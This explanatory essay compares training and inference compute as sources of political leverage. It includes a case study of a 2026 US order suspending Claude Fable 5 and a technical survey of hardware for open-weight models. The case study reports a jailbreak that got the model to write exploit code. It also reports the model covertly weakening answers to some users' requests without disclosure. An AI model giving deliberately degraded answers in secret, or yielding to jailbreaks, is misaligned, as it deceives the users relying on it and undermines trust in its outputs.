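# Inference compute and training compute as sources of political leverage

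## Training hardware, inference hardware and political leverage

AI developers and their customers need computing power ("compute") for training and inference. Training compute is the computing work and hardware used to produce or change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training a model takes a large cluster of chips weeks or months. Inference compute is the computing work and hardware used to run the finished model to answer a question, write some code or carry out a task.

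Only a few companies can train a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time. Far more people and organisations own, or could buy, hardware good enough for inference, from racks of servers down to laptops. Someone who has the hardware and a copy of the weights can keep using a model after its developer withdraws it, raises its price or goes bankrupt. People disagree about how much independence this gives, and much of the disagreement stems from how training and inference work.

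### What the chips do

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the cluster runs a batch of text through the model to get a probability for every possible next token at each position. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next tokens and computes an error. In the backward pass, it works back through the model's layers to compute the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and starts the next batch.

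A frontier training run spreads each batch over thousands of chips. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and computes gradients for its own share of the batch. The groups must average their gradients before the next step so that every copy makes the same update. Most frontier models are too big for one chip, so the chips within a group also exchange intermediate results many times in each step.

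During inference, the chips run the prompt through the model, choose the next token, add it to the text and run the model again, without computing an error or updating the model. A 500-token answer takes about 500 sequential forward passes, because each token depends on those before it. But different users' answers don't depend on each other.

### Counting the operations

Two approximations cover most of the arithmetic. N is the number of active parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, and only those weights count as active.

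- Training takes about 6ND operations.
- Generating one token takes about 2N operations.

The forward pass takes 2 operations per token for each active weight. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that these are one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes twice as many operations. *TESSERA v2* (2026) counts the operations per token for a single layer with n weights: 2n to compute the output, 2n for the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs (which the layer below needs to continue the calculation), and 2n for the gradient with respect to the weights, for a total of 6n.

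Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. Generating one token takes 2 × 10¹¹. The training run therefore uses as much computing as generating 60 trillion tokens, three times the length of the training text. On these approximations, the factor of three holds for any model because the model's size cancels out.

The Nvidia H800, a data-centre chip designed for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The paper assumes that training achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that peak. At those rates, one chip would need between 1,100 and 2,600 years for the example run, so finishing in ninety days would take roughly 4,500 to 10,400 chips. At the same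 rates, the arithmetic for a single generated token would occupy one chip for about a thousandth of a second, if its memory could hold the model.

Both formulas ignore attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the others in the text. Attention usually took less than a tenth of the total compute for GPT-3 and its contemporaries, but the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length. According to the formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), attention takes as much compute as the rest of a layer once the text's length in tokens is six times the layer's width. For a width of 10,000, this happens at 60,000 tokens, which a modern coding task can easily reach, though newer designs reduce the compute needed.

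The other omission is that a training run now includes a good deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) accounts for both by adding two terms to the usual 6ND: 2N for each token the learning model generates, and 2N, where N is the teacher's size, for each token the teacher scores. All of this counts as training compute because its purpose is to change weights. But generation has the looser hardware needs of inference, so it is the easiest part of training to move out of the main cluster.

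### Why training gathers in one place

The chips need fast links because they have to average their gradients at every update. If the example model uses all its weights for every token and the chips store each gradient in two bytes, one full set of gradients comes to 200 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit link inside a data centre carries that in four seconds, and engineers divide the load over many links. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need almost four and a half hours. With 20 million tokens in a batch, the run takes a million updates, so sending the gradients alone would take about 500 years over the home connection.

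*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls training "irreducibly centralized" for this reason, which is too strong because some algorithms let distant machines synchronise far less often. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats these algorithms as a serious problem for any policy that relies on spotting big clusters. Still, a developer that can keep all its training hardware in one building has a large advantage over one that can't.

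Inference needs much less from the network than training does. A user sends a few kilobytes of text and gets a few kilobytes back, so an operator can put the chips wherever there are electricity and customers. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), on data centres and the power grid, describes inference fleets as many smaller sites, typically of 10 to 30 megawatts each, near cities and on ordinary distribution lines. Like training, running one copy of the very largest models has tended to need a tightly linked cluster, as *Beyond Training* points out. But separate copies don't need to communicate with each other, so they can sit on different continents.

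Small models can run on a laptop. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that chips such as Apple's M4 Max can run models of up to 20 billion active parameters fast enough for conversation. Local models of that class matched or beat frontier models on 71.3 per cent of the chat and reasoning queries in its comparison, up from 23.2 per cent in 2023. Those queries were single questions with single answers, which are an easier test for small models than long tasks with many steps.

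Inference can be scattered, but running it on a chip at home costs more per token than running it in a busy data centre. To produce a token, a chip has to read every active weight from memory, and it can use the same reading for dozens of users at once. A data centre splits the cost of each reading among its customers, which someone running a chip only for themselves can't do.

### Which chips can do which job

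Data-centre chips like Nvidia's H100 can handle both training and inference, since training includes the forward pass used in inference. Chips that can run models often can't train them, because a chip built only for inference can omit the memory for gradients, the more precise arithmetic needed for tiny weight updates, and the fast links to thousands of other chips. The OECD's survey of cloud computing sorts chips into those that can train, fine-tune and run models (the H100, Amazon's Trainium), those that can only fine-tune and run them, and those that can only run them, such as Amazon's Inferentia. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a modest amount of data. The V100, Nvidia's flagship of 2017, is now in the middle group, so chips drop to lower groups as models grow.

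That survey doesn't cover phones and laptops, but the earlier calculations show that they can't train frontier models. A laptop that sustained a tenth of the H800's rate would need more than 10,000 years for the example run, and it couldn't hold the model, gradients and optimiser state in memory. A hundred thousand connected laptops would have enough computing speed but too little bandwidth between them. Laptops can still train small models and fine-tune somewhat larger ones.

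Owning training hardware therefore also provides inference capacity, but owning inference hardware does not provide training capacity. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that the chips used for a training run can afterwards run a vast number of copies of the new model. He cites an estimate of "millions" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In the example, a cluster that finished training in ninety days could, at the same efficiency, generate 7.7 million tokens a second, enough for about 150,000 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. Inference uses chips less efficiently, so the real figure might be a third to a half of that, still far beyond any household or town hall.

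Leading AI developers divide their compute between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, which includes training, and half to inference for around a billion users. The research share was higher in 2024, when OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. The 2025 split is a rough estimate, and another Epoch AI analysis uses 40 per cent for inference. Based on leaked financial projections, Epoch AI also puts Anthropic's 2025 inference share near 40 per cent.

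The run that produces the released model uses the smaller part of the research half, and most of the rest goes to experiments. The 6ND formula therefore understates the compute needed to be a trainer. A government or consortium that bought just enough chips for one frontier run would have none left for the experiments that show how to do it well.

The split between training and inference is less clear for the industry as a whole. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI compute went to inference, but they relied on figures from Google, Amazon and Nvidia that covered services like search and voice assistants and partly dated back to 2019. *From Barrier to Bridge* puts inference at less than half of AI's energy use in 2026. I would not use either to estimate the split at frontier developers, which, according to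 Epoch AI, use less than half of the world's AI compute.

### Four positions that people confuse

Talk of "having compute" or "having AI" runs together four situations with quite different consequences.

| Position | What the holder can do | What the holder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Owning training hardware | Train models, run them, and decide who else may use the chips | Staff, data, electricity and replacement chips |
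| Renting training hardware | Train and run models while the contract lasts | The owner's continued cooperation |
| Holding weights | Copy, run and modify the model | Hardware to run it on |
| Owning inference hardware | Run any model that fits and whose weights are to hand | Weights, and someone to train better ones |

The best-known AI developers mostly rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Even a laboratory inside a company that owns chips may not control them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that a large part of Google's compute goes to outside customers and other internal uses rather than to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Control matters because chips have what Sastry and colleagues call excludability, meaning that whoever physically possesses a chip can stop others from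 using it, even just by unplugging the network cable. A developer that rents its chips could therefore train a frontier model and have nowhere to run it if its contract were cancelled.

A chip can do only so much work, and two people can't use it at once, but a file of weights costs almost nothing to copy. A developer that has published its weights has no practical way of getting the copies back, so it matters whether a model is open or closed. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, subject to a licence. The weights of a closed model stay with its developer or the developer's partners, and customers use the model through an API, an interface that carries their requests to someone else's servers. These customers hold none of the four positions, however much they pay.

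Some cases fall in between. A firm that uses an open-weight model through a cloud host owns no hardware, but if that host drops the firm, it can run the same weights with another host. A country may have a data centre on its soil that a foreign company runs. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI sell to governments as "sovereignty". These packages give buyers more control over infrastructure, data and local deployment, but they often change the buyers' dependencies rather than remove them.

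### Two kinds of leverage

Protective leverage is the ability to keep operating when a supplier or government cuts off access. Coercive leverage is the ability to harm someone by withholding what they need.

A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has protective leverage against the model's developer, because the bank can keep working if the developer stops serving its country. It has almost no coercive leverage, because the developer would lose at most one customer. A developer has coercive leverage over a hospital that has built its records system around the developer's closed model, and a cloud company has it over a developer that rents its servers. These threats work only while the other side has no decent substitute. One party's protective leverage therefore reduces another's coercive leverage, which is the main reason to want protective leverage even if one never expects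 to use it.

Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* applies much the same idea to middle-sized states. It recommends that they pool a deliberately small amount of compute, too little to compete with the United States or China but enough to make "dependence reversible". It argues that without this fallback, powerful suppliers can ignore a state's rules just when the rules matter.

Protection can also be partial. A model that keeps working may be a year behind the best, or too slow for the number of people who want to use it. Keeping the same capabilities is also less useful if competitors improve theirs.

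### The dispute

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that widely held AI can keep ordinary people powerful. They start from oil states, where the government lives on oil revenue, doesn't depend on taxing its citizens' work, and so has little reason to invest in them. They think that once AI can do most valuable work, every powerful state and company will be in the same position towards nearly everyone.

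Drago and Laine propose, in part, to spread the technology through open weights, models that a small business can easily fine-tune, personal control over data, training runs distributed across many sites, and local compute. They eventually hope for "a GPU in every home" (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work). Their precedent is the personal computer. Without it, they say, computing would have kept helping large companies and bureaucracies to centralise. A shopkeeper or engineer whose model captures her own judgement and local knowledge still has something to sell, which gives the powerful a reason to care about her. Many capable actors are also harder to dominate than a few, and open models hold prices down. Drago and Laine imagine a system that can mostly replace a skilled worker for $20,000 a year, which would be a bargain for an employer but more than most individuals could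 afford. Competition from open weights would keep the price from staying that high.

Advocates of private inference acknowledge that good chips are expensive and that pooled inference is cheaper. They want to lengthen the period in which people still matter economically, so that institutions have time to adapt, but they don't consider this kind of technology an "infinitely durable fix".

The opposing view is that whoever trains the models keeps control. Its nearest academic statement was published a year before Drago and Laine's essay and concerns states. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) checked which chips six big cloud providers offered in each country in October 2023. Seventeen countries hosted chips suited to training, thirteen had only older chips better suited to inference, and the rest of the world had no public cloud AI chips. They argue that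 a government in the first group can demand audits before a training run begins and so shape which systems reach the world market, while a government in the second group can mostly just decide which finished systems may run on its territory. The census counted types of chip, not quantities, and a later count reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found 33 countries with AI chips in the cloud, 24 of them equipped for training. The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Applied to a household or a firm, it implies that the owner of inference hardware can choose among existing models but has no say in which models exist, what their developers trained them to refuse, or whether another will be made.

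I think the two sides are partly talking about different kinds of leverage. A chip at home protects its owner, but Drago and Laine's theory requires more than protection, because citizens in the oil state lack bargaining power when nobody loses anything if they withhold their work. The local knowledge and data they put into the machine would restore that power, but if a larger model in a data centre can do as well without those, the owner has a working computer whose output nobody needs. The trainers' side also has a gap, because controlling the next model doesn't give them control over the last one if its weights are already public, and they gain little by withholding a release when a rival publishes something similar.

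Ord notes that if the best results come to depend on using far more compute on each task, open weights lose much of their value to people with little hardware, because the developer no longer bears most of the computing cost in advance. In a footnote, Drago and Laine raise an objection to their own argument: when powerful AI becomes cheap enough for everyone, richer incumbents may buy something more powerful still. Whether that ruins small owners depends on whether each further gain in intelligence brings more advantage than the last, as it can in a race to a scientific discovery, or less, as when success depends on information that intelligence alone can't supply. Drago and Laine know of no general argument either way.

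## Claude Fable 5: what happened when access was withdrawn

In June 2026 a US government order showed how quickly the customers of a closed model can lose it.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In its launch post, Anthropic called it more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. The company released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for risky requests. If a request seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

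### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, with criminal and civil penalties for violations. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order also covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's own employees.

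Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Requests to the two models were returning errors by 9:59 p.m., according to AI Central's *Grounded*, but that newsletter gets the week's weekdays wrong, so the time may be unreliable too. According to Anthropic's notice to developers, relayed by the Estonian technology site AM.ee (2026), new sessions in Anthropic's own products moved to another Claude model, sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in an error, and API requests for it failed.

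Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. Anthropic later added that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

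Anthropic thought this was far too little to justify a recall. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. It also argued that nobody can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that applied this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

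Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, found this defence awkward given Anthropic's marketing, which had presented the model as exceptionally dangerous without safeguards. The two claims are compatible if the safeguards held and the Amazon technique gave access only to routine abilities, but the evidence for this comes largely from Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic had also acknowledged in its launch post that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour.

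The order's legal basis was also doubtful. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers, one to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and one to inform a particular company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has often sent private letters under the second power to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export specialists told the Miami Herald that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how people use a closed model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that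 the law didn't require them to.

None of this helped anyone who was using Fable 5 that Friday. Anthropic was the party facing prosecution, and it complied within hours.

### How access came back

Mythos 5 returned first, after Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on 26 June for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Reddie, 2026). About 100 organisations regained access this way, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been available for three days before it was withdrawn, returned for users worldwide on 1 July after an absence of almost nineteen days.

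Anthropic made concessions in return. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Customers had no part in these talks, and when they regained access, Fable 5 refused more of their work than before.

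### Why one letter was enough

Every request to a closed model includes the customer's credentials and the name of the model. The provider's server checks that the account may use that model before passing the text to the chips that hold the weights. A busy application goes through this check thousands of times a day. The provider withdraws the model by changing a setting, and the next request fails.

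A government that wants to stop millions of people using a closed model needs to compel only one company. Buying access through a middleman makes no difference. Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models through a single gateway, also suspended Fable 5 for all its users and said it didn't know if or when the model would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Anthropic also had to restore the model separately on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

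Some businesses may not know they depend on a particular model. The National Law Review article advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for anything that called Fable 5, including software that automatically adopts the latest model.

The damage was limited because the order named only two models. Opus 4.8 and the rest of the Claude range kept working, as did competitors' models. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, had put Fable 5 about 10 to 20 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and other frontier models, so most customers who switched to an older model got worse results but could carry on. Hardly anyone could have built a business around Fable 5 in three days. The loss of Mythos 5 probably hurt more, since its users had few substitutes. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the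 loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

The suspension is good evidence of how fast a government can cut off a closed model and how many people it can cut off at once. The harm a cut-off would do is harder to judge from this case, because the model was new and its replacements were already running. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's customers reach through the same servers and checks as Fable 5, stayed available only because Lutnick hadn't named it. A hospital that had relied on one model for two years and then lost every Claude model for six months would be much worse off. We also can't infer from a single order, lifted after negotiation, how often governments will use this power.

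### Weaker answers without notice

A developer can also use its control over a model to weaken answers without refusing requests. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The model's system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, contained a paragraph about requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that the user couldn't see. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

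Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools in this underhand way. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. He thought the frontier would advance as before, with power more unevenly shared. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy strengthened the case of those who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly.

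Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". In a notice to developers, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes time to get right. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and so catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic promised to start visibly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 that week and to give API customers a reason for each refusal. It kept the restriction itself, which Willison would have preferred it to drop entirely.

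Three requests in ten thousand is a small share, but those requests came disproportionately from people who might train competing models. Anthropic was using its control over inference to slow down rivals in training. Hidden weakening is also harder to escape than a shutdown, because a customer who gets a poor answer may think the question was hard, while one who gets an error knows to try another supplier. Users learned of this policy because Anthropic disclosed it, and a company that kept quiet could probably have continued for much longer.

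### The same week with downloaded weights

Someone running an open-weight model on their own server would have seen no change on 12 June. Their requests stayed on that server, so no outside company could refuse them, weaken the answers or switch to another model. They also kept control of their data, whereas Anthropic had begun storing all Fable 5 traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days to investigate misuse.

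A government could still forbid people to use a model they had already downloaded, or seize their machines. But a letter to the developer would not remove those copies, so the government would have to find the owners and enforce the ban against each of them, in many countries where its law doesn't apply.

However, the best downloadable models trailed the best closed models by some months, and running one took a server full of data-centre chips. Laptop owners had to use even smaller, weaker ones. The gap with Fable 5 would have been widest on long jobs, because its lead over Anthropic's other models grew with the length and complexity of the task.

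There may have been no gap on the narrow task that prompted the order. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Moonshot had published the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models. If K2.7's weights were also public, the government spent almost three weeks blocking an ability that anyone with enough hardware could have used.

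Even so, most API customers were probably better off during the suspension than someone who owned downloaded weights. The customers had lost Fable 5 but could still use Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were likely stronger than anything the owner could run. Downloaded weights would have kept working under a wider order, but none came. This matters most to people outside the United States, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both American companies and a Commerce Secretary can send orders to both at once.

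### The British response

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI and online safety, took the suspension as a lesson about dependence. Q Radio reported that he wrote "Access to AI capabilities is crucial" in debates about national security and technological sovereignty. He also pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. That same month, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, he argued that sovereignty means a country has enough leverage to make its own choices about the technologies that matter, even if it doesn't own every layer.

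In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether growing reliance on American companies in health, education and security had made the country vulnerable. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, said Britain would build strength in "technologies that no one else can do without". That strength would give Britain coercive leverage, which can deter a government from targeting it. Such leverage would have done less in June, because the order covered every foreigner and Lutnick was concerned about a jailbreak.

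Hardware alone wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running. The European Commission had proposed a law on 3 June that aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, Fortune (2026) reported. But a European data centre without Fable 5's weights would have lost the model when everyone else did. If it had already installed an open-weight model, it could have run that as a weaker substitute for hospitals and public offices, provided that their software could switch to it.

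British MPs were still asking about American control at the end of the year. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), David Reed asked whether ministers had talked to the US government about Anthropic's decision to pause its next frontier model and about proposals to let that government temporarily halt advanced AI development. The Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, replied on 3 December that Britain regularly discussed AI with the United States and tested leading models before their release. He didn't say whether the two governments had discussed either matter.

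## Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8: what an owner can run, and on what

People who had downloaded a model's weights could have kept working during the Fable 5 suspension, but only if their hardware could run the model. Two open-weight models released in the summer of 2026 need very different hardware. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and runs on a gaming PC. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about a hundred times as many, and Nvidia tested it on a server with eight of its best data-centre chips.

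### The two releases

Moonshot AI launched K3 as a paid service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model's official description, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters and a context window (the most text it can work on at once) of about a million tokens. According to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, only Claude Fable 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ranked above K3 on a composite benchmark index in mid-July.

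Moonshot released K3 under its own licence. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* explains that a business that sells access to models, such as a big hosting company, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group earns more than $20 million a year. A hospital running K3 for its own staff wouldn't normally need an agreement. The licence also sets a branding requirement for very large products.

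Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August, according to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*. The model is licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and that Alibaba can't revoke for people who keep to its terms. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Alibaba also published the weights of its largest model, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, under a more restrictive licence.

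The developers' own test results give a rough idea of what the extra parameters buy. The Qwen figures come from Qwen, Alibaba's model team.

| Benchmark | Task | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 89.2 | 93.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 84.3 | 84.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs at the command line | 73.0 | 88.3 |
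| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 42.2 | 67.5 |
| JobBench | Professional work tasks | 33.4 | 54.3 |

The two teams used different software to run the models on some of these tests, so small differences in score mean little. The small model is close on science questions but far behind on software engineering and professional work. It has improved quickly, though. Its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, scored only 13.3 on DeepSWE.

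### How much memory the weights take

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. The memory they need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

| Bits per parameter | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 5,600 GB |
| 8 | 27 GB | 2,800 GB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 1,400 GB |

Developers have usually released models with 16 bits per weight, which allows 65,536 values. Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so a quantisation program divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block its own scaling factor, and rounds every weight to the nearest value available in its block. Each output of a layer is the sum of thousands of weighted inputs, so many of the rounding errors cancel out. Models usually lose little accuracy at 8 bits and rather more at 4.

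Moonshot reduced this loss by rounding K3's weights to 4 bits during the later stages of training, which let the model adapt to the rounding. Anyone who runs K3 at 4 bits is therefore running the model that Moonshot tested, whereas rounding Qwen3.8-27B to 4 bits after training makes it slightly worse than the model in Alibaba's results. An 8-bit version, such as Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 27B FP8*, is a compromise between size and quality, at 27 GB.

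NVIDIA (2026) measured the effect of converting K3 to NVIDIA's 4-bit format and cutting K3's attention weights from 16 bits to 8. Three of six benchmark scores rose and three fell, all by less than a percentage point. This suggests that converting between 4-bit formats does little harm, but the test didn't cover the larger reduction from 16 bits to 4 that a Qwen owner makes.

The K3 download is 1.56 TB (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), somewhat more than the 1.4 TB the formula gives. It is larger because the 4-bit format also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight, and because Moonshot kept the attention weights at 16 bits.

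### Working memory

The owner also needs memory for the conversation, because the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, but only 16 of them use full attention and store results for each token. Each of those 16 layers stores 2 × 4 × 256 = 2,048 numbers per token, so together they store 32,768 numbers, or about 66 kilobytes at two bytes per number.

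A 100,000-token coding session therefore takes 6.6 GB. The model's full context of 262,144 tokens takes 17.2 GB, more than the 4-bit weights do. The other 48 layers compress the earlier text into a fixed amount of memory, less than 0.2 GB in all. If every layer used full attention, the full context would need 69 GB, more than any gaming card could hold.

A gaming card with 24 GB can hold the 4-bit weights and the 100,000-token session, with a few gigabytes to spare. The full context brings the total to about 31 GB, which requires a second card or just fits on a 32 GB one. Nvidia's tested configuration for K3 uses eight B300 chips with about 2,300 GB of memory in total, and it still limits each conversation to 196,608 tokens, less than a fifth of what the model can handle.

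### How fast one person can run it

For a single user, reading the active weights from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives a simple upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

At 4 bits, Qwen3.8-27B takes up 13.5 GB, all of which must be read from memory to generate each token. Apple's M4 Max reads up to 546 GB a second, so it can generate at most about 40 tokens a second. A cheaper laptop that reads 100 GB a second can generate at most about 7, which is roughly as fast as a person reads. Reasoning models generate thousands of tokens before they answer, so a hard question might take ten minutes on that laptop.

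*Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) describes two years of running models at home. Hegghammer, an academic, wanted to process jihadi propaganda safely, among other things. In 2024 he paid £1,500 for two used Nvidia RTX 3090 gaming cards with a combined 48 GB of memory, and by October 2026 they ran Qwen3.8-27B at more than 50 tokens a second.

Each RTX 3090 reads 936 GB a second. The simplest way to use two is to put half the layers on each, but then only one card reads at a time, so the limit is the same as for one card: 69 tokens a second at 4 bits and 35 at 8 bits. If the software splits every layer so that both cards read at once, the limits double to 139 and 69. Hegghammer doesn't say which precision he uses, but the 16-bit version wouldn't fit in the cards' 48 GB. His 50 tokens a second is what one would expect from 4 bits with half the layers on each card, or from 8 bits with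 every layer split.

His result is therefore consistent with the formula, but it is a weak test of it. The hardware must read the stored results for the conversation as well as the weights, so a full context would cut the simple 4-bit limit from 69 to about 30. Suitable software can raise the speed, because Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict several tokens ahead. The software can check a batch of these guesses in one pass, so that one reading of the weights yields more than one token.

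### Why K3 needs so much memory and so little reading

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers contains 896 small networks called experts, and a router chooses 16 of them for each token, in addition to two that every token uses. This reduces the computation and the data read from memory for each token, but all 896 experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need a different 16.

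K3 reads an estimated 140 GB per token. It would read 52 GB if all 104 billion active parameters took 4 bits, but Moonshot stored some parts at higher precision. The dimensions in the model's description imply that the experts have about 2.72 trillion parameters, which take up 1,447 GB of the download at 4.25 bits each. The higher-precision parts make up the remaining 113 GB or so, and the model uses nearly all of them for every token. The 16 experts chosen in each layer add another 26 GB.

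A server processor with twelve channels of fast ordinary memory reads around 614 GB a second. If it had enough memory to hold K3, it could generate at most 4.4 tokens a second. Eight B300s, which each read about 8,000 GB a second, have a theoretical limit above 400 tokens a second for one user.

Hosting companies also benefit from serving many users at once. When the hardware generates a token for each of a thousand users, it needs practically every expert, so it reads all 1,560 GB but produces a thousand tokens from that reading. That is 1.6 GB per token, about a ninetieth of what a lone owner's hardware reads. The calculation ignores the users' working memory, which in practice would require spreading them over several servers. Even so, a sparse model like K3 suits a busy data centre much better than a single household.

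### Three ways to run open weights

| Arrangement | Example | Price | What it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop or gaming card | Two used RTX 3090s, 48 GB | £1,500 in 2024 | Qwen3.8-27B at over 50 tokens a second |
| Laptop or gaming card | One RTX 5090, 32 GB | Under $2,500 in August 2025 | Quantised models of around 30 billion parameters |
| Owned server | Hegghammer's estimate for a home data centre | £30,000 to £40,000 | The largest open models, probably slowly for K3 |
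| Owned server | Eight Nvidia B300s | Probably several hundred thousand dollars | K3 for up to 32 requests at once, in Nvidia's test |
| Rented from a host | K3 through an API | $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output | K3, with no hardware to buy |

Only the laptop, the gaming card and the server count as owned inference hardware.

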